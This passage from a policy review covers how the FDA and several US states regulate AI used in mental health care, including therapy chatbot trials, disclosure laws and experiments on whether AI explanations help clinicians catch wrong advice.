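| Reliability | Whether its answers stay consistent across repeated runs and rewordings |
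| Subgroup performance | Whether it works for people of different backgrounds, dialects and literacy levels |
| Acting in several steps | Whether it plans safely and stops for human approval before irreversible actions |

Statisticians call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20% risk of relapse do relapse. The FDA uses the word more broadly and would treat false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. A speaker at its November 2025 advisory meeting warned, according to the FDA's summary, that models can fail to recognise impossible questions and still express high confidence. A crisis detector would often be more useful if it returned "cannot tell" than if it gave a fluent justification for the wrong rating.

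No element on the list requires a product to give reasons for each output. Good reasons might improve a product's communication score, but a product that gave none could presumably still pass.

The FDA calls the step after benchmarking clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. Developers could run the product on past patients' data, or use it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff (shadow deployment). They could have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its outputs in real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, and the FDA says some products may not need one.

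Shadow deployment suits triage and crisis detection, because researchers can compare the software's hidden ratings with what staff decided and what later happened. It also creates an ethical problem, because the software may flag a patient whom staff have missed, and researchers need a rule for when to tell staff. Therapy chatbots would need a prospective study, since the other four methods cannot show whether patients get better.

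### Monitoring in exchange for earlier release

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if the developer monitors the product closely afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for declining performance. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, strongly favours the exchange, arguing that a study before release tests one version of the product in one population. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful because the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but, in Lenz's experience, has been reluctant to make them.

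The FDA's TEMPO pilot already tests a version of the idea. Limbic's telephone therapy agent, Unpacked, reached patients through it. The FDA announced the pilot in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays providers according to whether patients with chronic conditions improve. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas, including behavioural health.

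Data from such a pilot can reveal failures but cannot easily show that a product works. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many improve over the following weeks whatever they use. Without a comparison group, a company could mistake this recovery for an effect of its product.

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for clearer criteria for placing products on them. It objects to the word "competency", which may suggest a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also urges the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. In the Chamber's view, the risk depends on whether safeguards come between the output and a clinical decision. By that standard,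 an unsupervised therapy chatbot would still look risky, because the patient receives the treatment as soon as the reply appears.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be held responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This fits a system based on testing. It is harder to justify blaming clinicians for trusting a rating if they cannot see why the software gave it.

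Respondents to an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in use were similarly divided. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies asked the agency to rely on existing rules. In its response, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) called oversight fragmented and often inconsistent.

### What trials of therapy chatbots have found

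Proof of performance makes more sense for therapy than for any other use. A patient can read every reply, and a trial can show whether the conversations will relieve her depression, which an account of how the model chose its words would not.

Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the best-known trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 in the waiting group. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with the chatbot, and the differences remained at eight weeks.

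Staff monitored Therabot's messages after it sent them. They intervened 15 times over participants' safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, and a company that removed the staff could not claim the same evidence. The staff could identify the bad replies from the text, without needing the model's reasons.

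A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people who use any new treatment get attention and hope that people who wait do not. Researchers at Limbic used a harder comparison in a randomised trial of 540 adults, testing an AI app for cognitive behavioural therapy against digital workbooks for six weeks. Participants used the app more often and for longer, but anxiety and depression improved about equally in both groups. The products and participants differed from those in the Therabot trial, so this does not disprove the Therabot result, but it suggests that some of the benefit in trials with waiting lists may come from having any structured help.

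### Rare harms, new versions and single patients

Trials of this size miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 10% chance of including even one such case. At the same rate, a chatbot with a million users would seriously harm 1,000 of them. Attributing the harm to the chatbot would be harder still, because some people with depression become suicidal without using one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case per 1,000 to two, researchers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group.

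Benchmarks can provide some of this proof, since testers can simulate thousands of conversations with people who hint at suicide. They work best for dangers that people have already thought of. Reviewing real conversations could reveal other dangers, but random sampling is inefficient. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous reply, a million conversations will contain about ten, and clinicians who read a random 1% would probably see none of them. They would do better to focus on conversations that mention self-harm, medication or delusions, and on complaints from users and families.

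Changes to the product cause a different problem. A drug stays the same molecule after its trial, but a developer can alter a chatbot's instructions overnight, and the supplier of its underlying language model can replace that model. The FDA suggests rerunning the original benchmarks after a change. The confidential files it has proposed for underlying models could also include a commitment to give notice of updates. Rerunning the benchmarks would catch a new version that misses obvious suicidal statements, but it would not show that the new version relieves depression as well as the one in the trial unless researchers had established that benchmark scores predict how patients fare.

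Clinicians can also say little about an individual patient from average results. Suppose a good study found that one in 500 people whom a triage tool rated low risk later attempted suicide. In the invented intake case, the psychologist would learn from that figure how the tool performs across everyone with that rating, but not whether it took into account the bereaved man's remark about not seeing the point of most days.

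London could answer that doctors face this uncertainty with every trial. But a doctor who prescribes a drug can usually check whether her patient resembles the trial's participants. With the triage tool, it also matters how the software handled this man's words, and a list of the study's participants cannot show that.

It would help to let users change the input and see what the model does, as Babic and colleagues suggest. If the psychologist deleted the remark that worried her and the rating did not change, she would have good reason to think that the rating did not reflect the remark, and she could phone the man.

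## The case for duties owed to the user

The psychologist could delete the bereaved man's remark and rerun the software because she received his answers. People who tell a chatbot about their depression at home usually have no psychologist reading the conversation, so a rule that helps clinicians check software does little for these users.

Some psychologists, digital health specialists and state legislators want developers to owe duties directly to users. A developer would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, what the product is for and what it cannot do. It would also have to explain what happens if the software detects a crisis, who can read what users write and how to reach a human.

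Several speakers at the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2025 argued for duties like these. The minutes, FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), record that Stephen Schueller, who spoke for the Society for Digital Mental Health, and Aubrey Shick wanted plain-language information and clear statements of what a product is for. Andy Molnar, who works on digital health policy, wanted disclosure to increase with risk. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association pointed out that people use some products for mental health support even though companies market them for another purpose. She asked for a public list of tools that the FDA has cleared, so that people could identify them.

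These duties can be met without explaining each reply. A user cannot check why a language model chose a particular sentence, but she can act on simpler facts. If she knows that nobody is monitoring the conversation, she can phone a crisis line instead of waiting for the chatbot to send help. If she knows that staff may read it, she can decide what to write.

### The committee's prescription chatbot

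FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025) explains that the agency called the meeting because demand for mental health services was rising and there were too few providers. The FDA asked the advisory committee to consider a hypothetical therapy chatbot that runs on a language model and that a clinician prescribes for use at home. The imagined patient has major depressive disorder, is often tearful because of stress, and has always refused therapy but is willing to try software.

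The committee thought such a product could give people earlier access to therapy, especially in rural areas. It wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to rule out other causes such as substance use, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. The app could include a single button for reaching emergency services or other support, and could remind the patient what it was for.

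According to the FDA's 24-hour summary, the committee wanted the product to make clear that it was not a human therapist. The committee wanted the label to state the product's purpose and limits, who can prescribe it, what to do in a crisis and how the company uses the patient's data. The label should also warn against overuse and describe the source of the data used to study the product and how the developer showed that it worked. Several members thought information about the underlying model could help too.

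The evidence would be the hardest part of a label to explain to a patient. If the label reported only that users improved more than a control group, few readers would ask what the control group received. The committee doubted that waiting lists were a good comparison. A more honest label might state that people who used the chatbot for four weeks improved more than people who received nothing. The name of the underlying model would mean little to most patients, but a researcher could use it to check whether the same model had caused problems elsewhere.

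### Removing the prescriber

The FDA then asked about three ways of expanding the product's use. The company might sell it without a prescription to people already diagnosed with depression. It might let the chatbot diagnose and treat depression by itself in people who had never seen a clinician about it. Or it might let the chatbot do the same for several conditions related to sadness.

The committee considered all three much riskier than the prescription version. It would consider sales without a prescription only for mild depression, and only with a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis and strong evidence that the chatbot worked as well without supervision as with it. Members objected to autonomous diagnosis because they judged that the AI systems of the time could not reliably rule out other illnesses, assess severity or detect suicidal thoughts. They thought the version for several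 conditions was the riskiest. They also feared that poorly served groups would get chatbots while other people got clinicians.

Without a prescriber, the label would become many users' main source of information about the product. Yet the committee asked for more evidence and tighter controls, and did not suggest that a better label could replace the clinician. That seems right. A label can state that a chatbot is only for mild depression, but a severely depressed person may not realise that this excludes them.

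Members were even less comfortable with unsupervised use by children and adolescents. For prescribed use in that group, they wanted limits on use, data sent back to the clinician, and large trials involving specialists in children's mental health.

Two speakers disagreed about how far to restrict access for adults. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research opposed selling devices for major depression without a prescription, and doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, warned against making these products prescription-only, given how many people already use unregulated language models.

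### State laws that restrict AI therapy

Without waiting for the FDA, Illinois and Nevada restricted the use of AI in therapy in 2025, but they put little emphasis on explaining it.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to draft a treatment plan, but must review and approve the plan. The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".

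These rules affect all three uses of language models. A therapy chatbot would be unlawful even if a clinician supervised it, the way clinicians supervise Unpacked, Limbic's telephone agent. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes conversations meant to understand a client's thoughts or experiences, so a therapist would probably break the law by leaving intake interviews to a chatbot. A therapist who used software to search clients' messages for signs of suicidal thinking might be letting it detect a mental state. Reviewing each alert would not make this lawful, because under the Act review can do that only for recommendations and treatment plans.

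Illinois requires an explanation only when a therapist wants to use AI on a recorded or transcribed session. She must tell the client in writing that she will use it and for what purpose, and the client must agree. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Companies also may not claim, or program the AI to claim, that it is a therapist. Clinicians may use AI for administration but not in direct care. The law does not require a chatbot to tell users anything, but a state agency must publish advice on using AI for mental health and on free or cheap help in a crisis.

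Neither law exempts products that the FDA has authorised. The committee's prescription chatbot could therefore be unlawful in both states even after federal approval, unless a court held that federal device law took priority.

### What professional review can cover

The FDA's fourth criterion for exempt decision support depends on what a developer intends, but Nevada regulates what clinicians do. Clinicians there must independently review the accuracy of session notes and billing records that AI produces, and their licensing board may discipline those who do not. This review is fairly easy because the clinician can compare the notes with what she remembers of the session.

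Checking a treatment plan in Illinois is harder because the Act does not require the software to show which facts it used. A therapist could approve a plan that seems sensible without noticing that it does not account for an earlier suicide attempt.

Live conversation is a bigger problem for any rule of this kind. A professional can approve a plan before the client sees it, but approving every reply would make the conversation too slow. Chase Chick, who runs the app company Gray Sky AI, described a compromise to the FDA's committee. In the company's app, a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation raises possible abuse or a risk of harm. Chick thought regulations should require companies to employ enough counsellors for their users. Even then, the counsellors would depend on the software to identify which conversations needed them.

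### State laws that require notices

Utah chose to permit mental health chatbots and regulate what they disclose. The version of Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 covers a chatbot if its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. The second test could cover a product even if its supplier denies any medical purpose in the small print. The law excludes software that only matches people with human therapists, so it does not cover some triage tools.

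The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) requires a covered chatbot to tell users that it is AI and not a human before they first use it, after seven days without use, and whenever they ask. The supplier may not sell what users type or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. It may share health information only in limited cases, such as with a contractor that helps run the chatbot. The law does not require the supplier to explain the product's limits. It also sets requirements for suppliers' chatbot policies and gives legal presumptions to suppliers that comply.

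California and New York regulate companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) covers only systems designed to simulate such a relationship, and excludes those designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency. The seller of a general-purpose chatbot would therefore find it easier to argue that the New York law does not apply.

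New York and California both require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide a companion without such a protocol. California also requires companies to publish details of their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued.

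The published protocol is the nearest thing in these laws to an explanation of how a chatbot works. A parent could read it before letting a child use the product, and a researcher could test whether the chatbot follows it. But neither law gives users a right to know why the chatbot missed their message or wrongly treated it as suicidal.

New York requires companies to tell every user, at the start of an interaction and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). California requires this notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. It always requires the notice for users the company knows to be minors, with reminders every three hours.

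The table includes a second New York law, which takes effect in January 2027. The penalties for New York's companion law come from the New York State Senate's *Enforcement*.

| Law | What must be disclosed, and to whom | Must a licensed professional review outputs? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI in therapy | To therapy clients: the use and purpose of AI on recorded or transcribed sessions | Yes, recommendations and treatment plans | State licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |
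| Nevada, AI in mental health care | Nothing to chatbot users | Yes, session notes and billing records | State health division, up to $15,000 per violation; licensing boards for clinicians |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | To all users: that it is AI; which messages are advertisements | No | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation |
| California, companion chatbots | To minors and to adults who might be misled: that it is not human; to the public: the suicide protocol | No | Injured users, who can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses if higher |
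| New York, companion chatbots | To all users: that it is not human; to those who express suicidal thoughts: crisis services | No | Attorney general, up to $15,000 per day |
| New York, chatbots used by minors | No new notice | No | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |

### What 2026 added

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws similar to Illinois's, and Tennessee prohibited companies from advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional, according to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado and Maine. Tennessee's law restricts only what companies claim, so "ban" is too strong a word for it.

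California also considered a bill, Senate Bill 903, that would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to So (2026) in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*. Moen reports that the state vetoed its AI therapy bill, which appears to be Senate Bill 903.

A California law signed in September limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California will also require independent audits of whether companies comply with a law on chatbots' risks to children.

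New York's governor signed the state's law on minors on 28 October (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes beyond notices and prohibits twelve kinds of chatbot behaviour. A chatbot talking with a user under 18 may not suggest that it has human emotions, flatter the user, or discourage them from seeking professional help. The law includes general-purpose chatbots because it covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

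One of the twelve prohibitions bars a chatbot from using personal information, including about the user's mental health, that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The rule should make it harder for a chatbot to build a false friendship, but it could also make crises harder to detect. If a girl described a plan to kill herself on Monday and wrote on Tuesday that she felt calm and had given away her guitar, the chatbot apparently could not connect the two conversations. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which may complicate enforcement.

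The federal government could still limit what states do. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little to regulate it. But a warning does not cancel a state law. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to strike it down.

### Whether notices change anything

Some people who advised the FDA doubted that notices would have much effect. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, thought that people would keep trusting the software too much however many reminders they saw, and that regulators might have to restrict its functions instead.

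Jacobson was asked whether reminders stop people from treating a chatbot as human, and he answered that Therabot continually signals that it is a tool. His team's trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it could not show whether those signals made any difference. To test this directly, researchers could give a notice to a random half of a chatbot's new users. A week later, they could ask all the new users whether a human reads their messages and what would happen if they mentioned suicide. California's annual reports will not provide this evidence because they will count the referrals chatbots issue, not the people who call.

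States most often require a notice that the chatbot is software, but this may be the least useful notice. Many people who open ChatGPT already know it, and knowing it does not prevent attachment. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee about patients whose relationships with AI tools undermined their plans to see more people. Such patients might learn more from being told that the chatbot tends to agree with them, or that no one will notice if they stop replying.

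Some duties help even people who never read a notice. Utah's limits on selling data protect every user, and a published suicide protocol is useful even if only a few journalists and researchers study it. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT proposed going further by requiring developers to let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test their models, including in simulated crises. Timing also helps, since a user who asks whether she is talking to a machine will probably read the answer.

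### Users in crisis

A person planning suicide tonight may be unable to weigh a paragraph about a chatbot's limitations. A prominent button to reach a human would help that person more than a fuller explanation. Developers can give the explanation earlier, when the user is calmer and can make choices in advance. The committee's suggestion that patients agree a plan with their clinician relies on such advance choices, as does OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, in which users choose someone for the company to notify.

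Explaining a crisis procedure in advance may change what people are willing to write. Under California's new law, a 15-year-old boy who knows that the company will alert his parents may get help sooner, or he may stop mentioning suicide. The company might catch more cases at first if it kept the procedure secret. But the boy would find out when his parents came to talk to him, and he might never again confide in a chatbot, or perhaps in anyone. Companies should tell users about the procedure in advance, even though some will say less as a result.

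### What bans take away

Critics object that laws like Nevada's take help away from people who have no other. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may prematurely deny its residents a safe and effective treatment. By contrast, *AI regulation in Nevada*, from the state's social workers' association, NASW Nevada, welcomes the law for ensuring that licensed professionals deliver care. But the law does not provide a therapist to patients who could not find or afford one before.

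Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that in the institute's reviews, digital tools for depression and anxiety helped most when people were receiving no other care. John Torous, a psychiatrist, worried that many of the underlying studies compared the tools with waiting lists or inactive controls, and Pearson agreed that the concern was valid. The reviews covered digital tools in general, so they do not establish that a chatbot built on a language model is safe or effective.

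Bans can also make that evidence harder to collect. A later Illinois bill proposed a limited exemption from the state's restrictions for genuine clinical research, with safeguards.

Bans also do not necessarily keep people away from AI. Nevada's law targets systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care, so a woman in Reno who cannot afford a therapist may lose access to a chatbot that psychologists designed and tested for depression. She can still describe her depression to a general-purpose chatbot, and Nevada does not require that chatbot to tell her what it will do if she mentions suicide.

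## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

People who want checkable reasons and people who want proof of performance disagree partly about whether explanations help clinicians catch errors or only reassure them. Experiments can help settle this by recording how clinicians respond to wrong advice from software, with and without an explanation.

### What to measure

Clinicians' reports of how much they trust a tool, or how confident they feel using it, are weak evidence of whether they catch its mistakes. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), clinicians chose worse drugs after wrong advice than after correct advice, but their confidence in those choices was almost identical, at 3.62 and 3.65 out of 5.

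Cases in which the clinician and the software disagree are more informative. Relative AI reliance is how often a clinician who starts out wrong accepts the software's correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a clinician who starts out right keeps her own judgement when the software is wrong. A clinician relies on software appropriately if both rates are high. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used both rates to study 223 dermatologists.

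Average accuracy can rise while the second rate falls sharply. In this invented example, a psychologist judges how urgently 100 patients need an appointment, then sees the software's rating and makes a final decision.

| Before she sees the rating | Patients | Right in the end, no explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| She and the software are both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
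| She is wrong, the software is right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| She is right, the software is wrong | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 77 | 80 |

With the explanation, the psychologist gets more patients right overall, but she gives up a correct judgement for six patients instead of one. Those six might be people in danger whom the software rated as low risk, while the eight extra patients she gets right might only have been spared an urgent call they did not need. The explanation would then have made the service more dangerous despite improving its accuracy, and a trial that reported only the totals would count it as a success.

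### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

Jacobs and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question in mental health care. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to each choose a drug for 17 invented patients with major depression. For twelve of the patients, clinicians saw a recommendation that the researchers had written and presented as the output of a machine learning model. For the other five, they saw no advice. A third of the recommendations were wrong, for example venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated each drug for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

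Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With correct advice they scored 0.384, a difference that could easily be chance. With wrong advice they scored 0.299, a statistically significant drop.

The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and some had an empty one stating only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Other explanations highlighted four features of the patient's history or listed relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who cannot sleep.

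| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Highlighted features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

No explanation made correct advice significantly more useful, and none appears to have protected clinicians from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored significantly lower with highlighted features than they did alone. However, they scored only slightly lower with highlights than with unexplained advice, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the highlights may not have made bad advice more persuasive. The prescribing rules did best, though that could also be chance.

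Clinicians also ignored many good recommendations. The simulated software would have scored 0.667 alone, while the clinicians who saw its recommendations averaged 0.356. One reason may be that the researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how much to trust the software.

A later Canadian experiment suggests that psychiatrists notice wrong treatment recommendations more easily than faulty summaries. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 psychiatrists and trainees notes from four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, and half of the summaries and half of the recommendations were faulty. On a five-point scale, participants rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and wrong ones 1.80. The gap for summaries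 was much smaller, with correct ones rated 3.60 and faulty ones 2.95, even though one faulty summary omitted the drug's side effects and serious stresses in the patient's life.

Participants also rated the same text lower when they believed it came from AI rather than a psychiatrist. But they only had to rate the advice, not act on it. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rated wrong recommendations as less helpful, but still made worse choices after reading them.

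### Highlights on scans

The best-known experiment on biased software comes from general medicine. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with diagnoses from AI models. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, which could have exposed the bias.

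On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without highlights and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of language models that give medical second opinions, summarises the result as showing that the visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. The highlights did not measurably reduce accuracy either. Unbiased models raised accuracy by 2.9 points without highlights and 4.4 points with them.

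Other imaging studies have found similarly small effects. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with highlights as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the highlights. The gain from the highlights was not significant, and it might have come from seeing the same scan a third time. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

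Tentative evidence suggests that highlights make people more suspicious of wrong predictions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants used software that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, average confidence fell by 0.154 among people who saw highlights and by 0.056 among people who saw only the prediction. After a correct prediction, confidence rose more with highlights. Supporters of explanations would expect this pattern, but the study was too small to confirm it.

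### Language models that give wrong advice

Language models write fluent advice on almost any case, so doctors may find them more convincing than a drug ranking or a highlighted scan. But early trials found that doctors gained little from them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access, so those with access must have passed over a lot of correct advice.

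*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the opposite danger by planting errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

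Physicians given the unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the altered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, accuracy on the three altered cases would have been about 62%. Diagnostic reasoning scores were also lower with the altered advice, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%.

The trial is good evidence that wrong advice from a language model harms diagnosis even when doctors are free to ignore it. It does not show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have without ChatGPT, because everyone had access to it. It also did not compare different explanations.

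A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists.

The chatbot trial compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. The recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly, so the physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's content. But the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot, so the trial does not show that they caught its errors.

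### Stated reasons

Two recent experiments tested whether doctors do better when a language model also writes out its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reported the more favourable result. In that experiment, 101 American radiologists were asked to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

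The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, 7.2 over the group given only a diagnosis and 9.7 over the group given a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's mistakes, but data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support only part of that conclusion. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was right or wrong.

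| What radiologists saw | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far less often when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a list. But when GPT-4 was wrong, the reasoning made almost no difference compared with a bare diagnosis. Its advantage over a bare diagnosis came from cases in which GPT-4 was right, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant benefit when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this excluded cases in which the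 format might have mattered most.

The quality of the reasoning also seems to have mattered little. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning agreed with a correct diagnosis 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% when it contained errors. Some would have reached that diagnosis anyway, but if they had been checking the reasoning closely, fewer should have agreed when it contained errors.

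Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested whether seeing ChatGPT's reasoning helps doctors more than seeing its suggested diagnoses alone. Each of 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first unaided, then with ChatGPT's list of ten possible diagnoses, then with its reasoning as well. The list improved their diagnoses, mainly among doctors who were not blood specialists. The reasoning added no significant improvement. When the list omitted the correct disease, doctors seldom improved, even after seeing the reasoning. The estimates for those cases are extremely imprecise, and failing to improve is less serious than abandoning a correct diagnosis.

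Research with people outside medicine has had similar results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants who saw an explanation but no sources answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, they did worse than people who saw its answer without an explanation.

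All these experiments measured how people respond to reasons, which is a separate matter from whether the reasons are faithful.

### Cited sources

A citation gives a clinician something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how doctors use citations. They built a system that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw the system's answers, judged whether each passage supported the answer it was cited for, and could change their own answers.

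Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system, and only one doctor did worse with it than without it. When doctors were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. They were clearly exercising some judgement, but they still gave up 35.4% of their correct answers when the system was wrong.

Doctors were more likely to follow the system's advice, right or wrong, when they thought at least one passage supported it. They accepted correct advice 76.9% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. But they resisted wrong advice only 34.8% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none. In 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, they abandoned a correct one.

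These doctors had reason to trust answers that the passages seemed to support. On questions that three doctors rated, the system was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in the passages, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Apparent support still misled them in a minority of cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease can look like proof without containing the fact that settles the question. A guideline that recommends antidepressants for depression would similarly look like proof to a clinician whose patient has undiagnosed bipolar disorder.

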